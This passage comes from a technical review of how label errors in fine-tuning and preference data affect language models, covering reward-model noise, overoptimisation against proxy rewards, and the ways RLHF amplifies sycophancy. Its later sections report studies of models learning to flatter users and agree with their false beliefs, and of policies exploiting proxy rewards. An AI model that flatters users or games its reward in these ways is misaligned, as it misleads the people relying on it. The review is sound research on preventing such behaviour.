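Sample efficiency would also reconcile this result with Patel and colleagues' favourable case, because learning from fewer examples is a disadvantage only when the errors form a pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model needs 200 examples to learn a pattern and a large one needs 50. If 100 examples in a set of 5,000 contain the same kind of error, the large model will learn it and the small one won't. If the 100 errors are unrelated, they contain no pattern to learn, and both models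 can still learn the correct one from the other 4,900 examples.

An earlier study by Wan and colleagues (2023), which Bowen and colleagues summarise, fits this account fairly well. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models from one family with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. When the bad examples all taught the same misclassification, the smallest model made that mistake 40% of the time and the two larger ones made it almost always. When the bad examples contained random text or one repeated phrase, the largest model was affected least. The match isn't perfect, because a repeated phrase is also a pattern, and three models from one family are weak evidence.

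The two results also concern different kinds of scale, since Patel and colleagues vary the amount of pretraining data while Bowen and colleagues compare models of different sizes, which may differ in other ways. They also concern different outcomes, and a model can pick up a narrow bad habit while its average accuracy hardly changes. The 2% in Bowen and colleagues' data is a share of all training examples, so it is not comparable with the 10% in the GPT-4o study, which is the share of wrong answers to the same kind of question.

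### Finding and replacing wrong answers

A developer can also try to remove errors before they harm the model. Networks tend to fit clean examples before they memorise wrong ones, so one family of methods treats examples with a high loss early in training as suspect. Another compares each recorded label with a language model's prediction. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes one such method, LAFT, in which Wang and colleagues (2023) used this comparison to sort examples into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups and trained on each group differently.

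Labels are simple to compare when there are only a few possible answers, but open-ended answers are harder because two explanations of the same medical symptom can both be right without sharing a sentence. In 2024, Luo and colleagues introduced RobustFT, which extended this kind of noise-robust training to open-ended answers by detecting suspect responses and relabelling them.

Relabelling should help more when the detector catches more of the wrong answers. Suppose 20% of the answers are wrong, the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, and 90% of the replacements are right. The error rate then falls from 20% to 6%. If the detector makes the same mistakes as the original writers and flags only 20% of the wrong answers, the error rate falls only to about 17%.

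The errors that survive in the second case are also likely to be more harmful. Scattered mistakes are easy to flag because a competent model's answers will usually differ from them. If the detecting model makes the same mistake, the wrong answer looks correct, and relabelling with that model's answers may add more errors of the same kind. The error rate can therefore fall while a larger share of the remaining errors follow the same pattern, and larger models may learn those errors fastest.

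## Reward models trained on noisy preferences

A preference label is wrong only when it marks the worse answer as the winner, whereas an example answer can be wrong in many ways. Researchers can therefore simulate rater errors by swapping the winner and loser in some pairs.

### Swapped labels

Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random 0% to 50% of its 160,800 training pairs, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter network that processes text but does not generate it, and Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google. The table shows how much accuracy DeBERTa lost and how strongly reward scores correlated with answer length.

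| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (points) | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy misses much of the damage from random label errors, because these errors shrink the gaps between scores but mostly leave the better answer with the higher score. The share of test pairs that Wu's models ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with no labels swapped to nearly zero with 50% swapped, although confident mistakes did not become more common.

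Errors in the test labels also hide some of the damage. Even at 10% swaps, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps. Accuracy against the recorded labels fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Wu also measured the margin, the average amount by which the recorded winner outscores the loser. Fitted curves suggest that swapping 16.3% of labels halves DeBERTa's margin, and swapping 32.6% halves Gemma's. Wu takes this as a sign that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and learning rate.

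Gemma's figure is also odd because the model kept more than half its margin. In the Bradley-Terry theory, a model that matches the noisy preferences exactly loses at least half its margin by the time 25% of labels are swapped, however noisy the labels were originally. Gemma's margins probably also depend on how far a single pass over the data had trained it.

The length column shows that the correlation between length and score nearly doubled between no swaps and 30% swaps, even though random swaps do not favour long answers. A likely reason is that noise makes quality harder to learn, while length remains easy to learn. Random errors in the labels can therefore produce a systematic error in the reward. The correlation fell back at 50%, but by then the scores had bunched together. The rank correlation at 50% was 0.39, though this is not comparable with the figures in the table. Labels that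 are half wrong contain no information about length or anything else, so this ordering presumably comes from the network's starting point or from the training process.

Wu also swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, chosen by margin. Swapping the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the clearest pairs changed only 23%. Under the simple theory, swapping clear pairs should do more harm, because a close call contains little information and a reversed clear choice trains the model on a serious error. Wu explains the result by arguing that much of the learning comes from close calls. If the result holds for other datasets, raters' real errors, which tend to cluster on hard pairs, do more harm than random swaps at the same rate.

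In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion about random flips. They flipped labels in four datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, all now several generations old. They concluded that reward models withstand flip rates of up to 30 or 40%. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy was 65%, keeping 79% of it leaves 51%.

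Larger models were not clearly more robust to label noise in that study. On HH-RLHF, the 350-million-parameter model kept 89% of its best accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 79%, while its chat version, which had already been through preference training, kept 93%. Prior training seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of parameters.

Noise also improved calibration. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 18 to 9 points, because models trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

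In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested noise in labels that record the strength of a preference as well as its direction, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones. A random label is as likely to favour the better response as the worse one, so replacing 50% of labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping 25%. The scores are percentage accuracies on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of reward models.

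| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Afsharrad and colleagues say performance at 25% matches the clean baseline. It does on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, though the 4-point difference there could be chance. In another set of runs, they moved labels one step along the scale, and the model scored 80.8 with 75% of labels moved but 84.6 with all of them moved.

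The paper calls the one-step errors "systematic", but each label is equally likely to move up or down, and a single step can't turn a preference for one answer into a preference for the other. The finding that these errors did little harm therefore doesn't apply to raters who all favour long answers.

### Adding more pairs

Developers can make up for random label errors by collecting more preference pairs, but in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a case where this failed. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and used an early version, with 16 million pairs, to track how a reward model's average benchmark score changed as its training set grew. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above that of the seed model, which was trained on a small, carefully chosen set. When they curated the pairs, the score kept rising, and it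 rose most when they added the largest batch.

In the first stage of curation, a language model wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators checked the notes and picked the better answer, using search engines to check facts and a language model to run code. Liu and colleagues then tested their current reward model against these human labels and searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Several language models labelled those pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. The team retrained the reward model on the new labels and ran the cycle eight times, which produced about a million pairs.

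A second, automatic stage handled the remaining millions of pairs. It kept a pair if the reward model agreed with the existing label, and otherwise used the language models to judge it. A separate reward model, trained only on labels that people had checked, also filtered the pairs.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the annotators' tools mattered. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, then added each set to the seed model's training data.

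| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added pairs (seed model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The notes, search engines and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before curation, the three sets' scores were within 0.6 points of each other, so a gain of 0.4 may not be a real improvement. The gain of 3.2 is clearly larger and suggests that many wrong labels come from raters who could have judged correctly with more information. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove those errors. In a related comparison, filtering by language models alone gained only 0.1 points, and adding similar human-labelled examples to their prompts gained another 0.9.

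The flat curve for uncurated pairs doesn't by itself show that wrong labels were the problem. Curation changed the prompts and answers as well as the labels, and it favored pairs similar to the model's past mistakes. The uncurated pairs may have been repetitive or irrelevant to the benchmarks. Shen and colleagues had already found that enlarging a dataset often failed to improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

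Random error is also a poor explanation for a completely flat curve. Liu and colleagues discarded 14 million of their 40 million pairs. If all of those were mislabeled, the error rate was 35%. Under the simple theory, random errors at that rate would still leave the 12 million uncurated pairs as useful as about 1.1 million clean ones. Yet around 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. Either many of the errors were systematic or something besides the labels was wrong with the data.

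The discarded pairs come closer to isolating the effect of the labels. Liu and colleagues took pairs that had failed their checks, swapped the winner and loser, and added the pairs back to the training set, which improved the score at every stage. In the final dataset, adding such pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The prompts and answers were unchanged from the uncurated pool, so they can't have been useless. Over this range, wrong labels seem to have capped at least part of the gain from more data until they were corrected.

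The comparison isn't exact, because some of the uncurated pairs may have been neither kept nor flipped. Training separately on the discarded pairs with each set of labels would give a more exact comparison. Some of the benchmarks also rely on judgments by language models, as the curation did, so part of the improvement could come from preferences those models share.

### Training larger models

Larger reward models did better when trained on curated labels. In the Skywork series, the average score rose from 70.9 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. But good data could outweigh size. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 75.2, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

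The WorldPM experiments by Wang and colleagues covered a wider range of model sizes with rougher labels. The training pairs came from the question-and-answer forum Stack Exchange. The winner in each pair was the answer with more net votes, counting the questioner's acceptance as an extra vote.

The size of the vote lead made little consistent difference to the reward models. Models trained on the narrowest leads scored 5 points lower on RewardBench than models trained on the widest, 4 points higher on RM-Bench, and about the same on a test of human preferences. A lead of one or two votes seems more likely to be an accident than a lead of eleven, so either narrow leads are more informative than they look, or training averaged out the extra noise.

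The effect of adding pairs depended on model size and the kind of test. The table shows how test loss changed as the training set grew.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted flaws | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Questions with a right answer | No general improvement | Fell slightly on two tests, rose on some harder ones | Fell throughout |
| Subjective preferences | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |

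The middle row is the best sign that larger models can learn more from imperfect labels. Voters sometimes choose confident but wrong answers. A model with enough mathematical ability can learn that correctness usually explains the votes, while a smaller one has to rely on features it can detect. But Wang and colleagues never varied the share of wrong labels, so the larger model may simply have been better at the tasks.

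Noisy test labels could account for some of the bottom row, because they distort loss more than accuracy. Suppose 70% of raters choose the better of two answers. A reward model that gives this answer a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer 50%. A model's loss can therefore rise as it grows more confident, even if it ranks more pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues' follow-up analysis largely deals with this problem by rescaling each model's score gaps to suit the test set before calculating the loss, and more training pairs still didn't help.

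The same analysis tested whether style was the cause. It combined the gap between a model's scores for two answers with the answers' differences in length, lists, headers and bold text, using the weights that best predicted the test labels. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and on HelpSteer2's labels from trained annotators. It remained slightly behind on labels written by GPT-4. The style of the answers had therefore hidden larger models' advantage on most of the subjective tests.

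Style doesn't explain why more data failed to help. Adjusting for style hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where the curve was flat anyway. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open but suspect that forum voters and test raters want different things in ways the study did not measure.

Genuine disagreement among raters limits how well any model can predict their choices, but the accuracy figures suggest that the models did not reach that limit early. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 forum pairs matched 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes. A model of the same size matched 66.0% after the full forum training and further training on about 800,000 general preference pairs.

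That later training also supports the idea of a mismatch in taste. When Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2, the one first trained on forum data matched 66.7% of the Arena votes after style adjustment, compared with 64.8% for one that had skipped that step. The model had learned something useful about subjective preferences from the forum, but this only became apparent after it was also trained on ratings from people closer to those in the test. The benefit shrank to under a percentage point when the later training used the largest of the three preference datasets.

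The models relied less on style when they were larger or had trained on more data. Early in training, one model correctly ranked 82% of the validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure then held steady while the second kept rising. Length was easy to learn and predicted the preferred answer in most pairs, but the model needed many more examples to learn what explained the rest. The Skywork models show a similar pattern on RM-Bench, where the gap between the easiest and hardest style conditions was 36 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 22 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

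This may also explain why random swaps made the model rely more on length in Wu's experiment. Noise reduces the effective number of labels, which leaves a model at the stage where length still dominates.

This improvement probably has a limit. Wang and colleagues found that the models' choices correlated with answer length more strongly than the votes did, so greater scale was correcting a shortcut that the models had added. Nothing in training pushes that correlation below the level in the votes. If voters overrate long answers, a larger model trained on the same votes should learn that bias accurately.

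### Discounting suspect labels during training

Checking labels by hand is slow, so several methods are designed to limit the influence of wrong labels during training. rDPO applies the usual loss correction for noisy labels to DPO, but it requires the error rate. Hölder-DPO works without the error rate, using a loss that ignores the most extreme outliers.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each rater is while the model trains. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, and η the estimated share of that rater's labels that are right. The chance that this particular label is right is then

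w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If a rater's η is 0.9, w is 0.69 when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 20%, and 0.32 when it gives it 5%. Training weights the recorded choice by w and the opposite choice by 1 − w. The average w across a rater's labels becomes the new estimate of that rater's η, and the process repeats.

For any rater who is right more than half the time, w is always larger than p, so each step still moves the model towards the recorded choice. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' claim that a low w reverses the direction of training. The new loss changes only the size of the step. At a p of 5%, it pushes with a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary loss. The method therefore amounts to a loss correction with a separate error rate for each rater, learned from the data.

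The proof that the method finds each rater's true reliability assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice, the ratings have to be used to correct the model's errors, and the model to correct errors in the ratings. If both are biased towards long answers, the method will rate the biased raters as reliable. The method also assumes that every comparison has a single right answer, so a rater with unusual but consistent tastes can look careless.

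Pan and colleagues use agreement between similar examples instead. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled answers to the model's predictions, giving priority to matches with similar texts and a label that fits the predicted score. It has to match only a set fraction of the data and leaves out the examples that fit worst. The best fraction was roughly one minus the label error rate, so a developer still needs some idea of that rate.

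Pan and colleagues added artificial noise to three datasets by flipping training labels, then measured how much of the variation in the clean test labels each method explained. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM raised that share from 9% to 31% on HelpSteer, from 40% to 46% on UltraFeedback and from 64% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest of 15 other methods reached 28%, 46% and 75%, so most of the gain came from handling the noise rather than from SelectiveRM in particular.

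They also varied the size of the language model that supplied the text representations, using PKU-SafeRLHF with flipped labels. The table gives the mean squared error for the Qwen2.5 models.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| 14 billion | 0.083 | 0.061 |
| 72 billion | 0.078 | 0.056 |

Making the model ten times larger reduced the error by about 10%, while discounting suspect labels at the smallest size reduced it by 24%. The relative benefit of discounting was no smaller at 72 billion parameters, so the larger model had not learned to ignore the flipped labels. However, these experiments trained only a small network on top of the language model, and a large model might behave differently if all of its parameters were trained.

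Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on preference data with natural label noise and no added flips. They combined it with DPO and three similar training losses on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured how often an AI judge preferred the models' answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. This win rate generally rose, by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also report gains on MultiPref, where several people rated each pair, so the method can compare raters.

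The 7-point gain is the best result among several combinations, and nobody knows how many of the original labels were wrong, so we can be less confident than in a flipping experiment that removing errors caused it. The judge also complicates the result, because Wang and colleagues found in the WorldPM experiments that raw AlpacaEval scores closely followed answer length.

Artificially flipped labels are also easier to detect than many natural errors. A randomly flipped label usually conflicts with the labels on similar pairs, and Pan and colleagues' method uses that conflict to detect it. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, as would happen if most raters preferred padded answers.

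## How rater errors pass into the trained model

Rater errors reach the policy through the reward model's scores, so their effect depends on how strongly training favours high scores. For the objective E[r] − β · KL, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 55 when β is 0.25. A lower β therefore means stronger optimisation and a larger divergence from the starting model.

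Developers can get a similar effect without training the policy by drawing n answers from the starting model and keeping the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-n, has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.0 for n = 8,192.

### Overoptimisation

The standard measurements of overoptimisation are now several years old. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold score rose by

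- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Both formulas rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the distance a policy can move before the gain starts to shrink and the largest gain it can make. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller b, while the value of a hardly changed.

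More data also helped, though proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. One pass over four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher score than one.

The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the winner. A proxy with limited size and data is therefore enough to produce overoptimisation, even without label noise. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want.

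They do work out what purely random errors in the reward would do. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of each point is real. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient, but true reward never falls. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within the range that the raters saw, and a policy trained on that pattern will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

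Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the gain in true reward is at most

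σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards across answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes each answer's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and it bounds the gain in two ways.

The first bound comes from the divergence budget, K. A policy that initially chooses without regard to reward can improve only by moving probability towards the upper tail of the reward distribution, which increases its divergence from the starting policy. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

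The number of comparisons sets a second bound. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of each of these could only pick the best, and the best of m normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. That limit is 3.0σ for 100 draws and only 4.3σ for 10,000.

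Neither argument depends on whether the labels are right, so the same upper limit holds for noisy labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias examine how near noisy labels can get to that limit when errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, which makes them most common on close calls. They consider comparing every pair in a set of √(2M) answers and ranking the answers by their share of wins. Each answer takes part in many comparisons, so the errors average out. They prove that the gain still grows at least in proportion to the square root of the smaller of K and log(p√(2M)), multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise. Noise therefore lowers only the constant, and that loss disappears as M and K grow without limit.

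The proof gives no useful estimate of how soon that happens. If the noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula equals σ, the proof's bound on the reward lost to noise drops below one σ only after about 10^71 comparisons. The real loss is probably far smaller, but only an experiment can show that.

In the paper's experiment, a gold-standard reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n. For the noisy version, they sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The table shows how much of the variation in that peak score (R²) each formula explained.

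| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The slow formulas clearly fit better than the fast ones, with or without noise. The experiment can't distinguish √(log M) from log M at the smallest size, because each fit had a free starting level and slope, which makes the two curves nearly identical over this range. The quality of a fit also reflects only the curve's shape, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

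Under this law, adding comparisons brings small returns even when every label is correct. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or 40%. The next 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add 22%. The early rise is steeper if p is small. At p = 0.01, the bound grows by 84% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A plot of quality against the number of preference pairs can therefore look nearly flat when nothing is wrong with the labels, so a team can't conclude from such a plot that rater errors have capped its model.

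The researchers used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

### Flipped labels and win rates

An older result seems to contradict the idea that noise changes only a constant. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, report that 10 percentage points more noise can cut a trained model's win rate against the starting model by 30 points. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and on assistant dialogue, again with a larger reward model as the gold standard.

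The 30-point drop occurred only when more than 40% of labels were already wrong. When less than 30% were wrong, adding another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half its comparisons, and training made the model worse only when the labels were completely random.

Combining the square-root-logarithmic law with the simple theory of random flips gives a curve of roughly this shape. If flips at rate e leave M labels worth M(1 − 2e)² clean ones, then for 300,000 labels:

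| Labels flipped | Equivalent clean labels | Fall in √(log M) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 192,000 | 2% |
| 20% | 108,000 | 4% |
| 30% | 48,000 | 8% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 14% |
| 45% | 3,000 | 20% |
| 49% | 120 | 38% |

Most of the damage occurs in the last few percentage points before 50%, where the labels lose their remaining information. Win rates use a different scale, so the percentages don't predict them.

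Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried errors concentrated on close calls and errors from a noisy copy of the gold model. At the same overall rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm, whereas in Wu's reward-model experiment errors on close calls did more harm. None of the three consistently favours a feature such as length. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't reduce the harm, but removing pairs with low-confidence labels helped against some kinds of noise.

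In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that larger policies gained less from training against a fixed reward model. They trained policies with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. When they trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and coding tests soon levelled off. They suggest that inaccurate reward models may be responsible.

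That explanation is possible, but Hou and colleagues never varied the number of wrong labels. They also measured the shrinking gains on reasoning tasks, for which they trained the reward model on whether answers were correct, not on raters' preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one even when the labels contained no errors, so larger policies may have less left to learn from a given reward model. The larger policy didn't overoptimise any sooner, either.

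One result from Hou and colleagues bears on rater errors. Policies did better on reasoning with a 32-billion-parameter reward model than with a 9-billion-parameter one, but the smaller reward model had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a test of general chat. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference data. They didn't test this, and a mismatch between the preferences in the training data and those the benchmark rewards would produce the same result.

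A shortage of good prompts can also limit performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the fall to this shortage.

### Why systematic errors grow

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers flatter the user. Random errors in the reward are as likely to favour a blunt answer as a flattering one, so on average they don't favour flattery. If raters like flattery and the reward model has learned to add 1 point for it, the odds of a flattering answer are multiplied by exp(1/β). With everything else equal, training has this effect:

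| β | Flattering answers after training | Divergence used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

A divergence budget offers little protection, because changing one common feature takes little divergence. Making every answer flattering uses 2.3 units, less than best-of-30 selection does. More labels from the same raters don't help either. The square-root-logarithmic law implies that a developer with more comparisons should allow more divergence, about 2.3 units for every tenfold increase in comparisons. This makes sense when errors average out, but if the raters share a bias, the extra divergence also lets training amplify it further.

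A bonus of 1 point is a strong bias, equivalent to raters choosing the flattering answer 73% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. But a weaker bias has the same effect under stronger optimisation. If raters choose the flattering answer only 55% of the time, the bonus is 0.2, and a β of 0.1 again raises flattery from 10% to 45%. The arithmetic is the same whether the bias comes from ordinary taste or, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk speculate, from stress.

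Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, and divide the starting model's answers to a prompt into those that agree and those that correct the user. Optimisation makes agreement more common exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

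The size of the change also depends on s(1 − s), where s is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a false claim. If s is close to zero, training has little agreement to amplify.

When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Strong optimisation can reverse the result, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose that correcting answers always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.3. Weaker optimisation (β = 2) reduces the share of agreeing answers from 10% to 8%, but stronger optimisation (β = 0.5) raises it to 38%. A team that checked for sycophancy only after light training would therefore wrongly conclude that further training would not increase it.

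Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer matter. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win more often. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so correcting answers get the higher reward on average.

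To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. On those questions, sycophancy became more common as n grew in best-of-n selection, and on the rest it became less common. This result would be nearly guaranteed mathematically if the researchers had measured the gaps on the same answers they used for selection. They had measured them on a different model's answers, so the test shows that the gaps carry over between models.

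The paper did not measure rater bias directly, so it doesn't show that raters caused the gaps. A reward model that can't identify the right answer could also score a confident falsehood above a correction, even if every rater preferred the truth.

The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages in the condition, or zero if agreement has the lower average. In the flattery example, the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the bonus. The developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which claims are false. The researchers haven't tested the correction in training.

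### Whether raters prefer agreement

The evidence on raters is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Agreeable answer's share of wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
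| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. On false or otherwise invalid claims about morals and relationships, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment was built to study differences in values, with annotators from five countries, so the bias seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what a study asks them to do.

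Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. The average biases are modest, but optimisation can amplify them. A 59% preference corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.36, which at a β of 0.1 would raise a behaviour from 10% of answers to about 80%. This calculation overstates the danger because it assumes that the bonus applies equally to appropriate and inappropriate agreement, and that agreeable answers weren't better in other ways. Still, a small average bias in the data does not rule out a large effect on the policy.

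Their own training experiment produced a small effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps against an automated judge, with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

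### Sycophancy and model size

In early studies, larger models were more sycophantic. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) told Google's PaLM models a user's view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked for the models' own opinions. The rate at which the models repeated the user's view rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, raised the rate by 26.0% in the smallest model.

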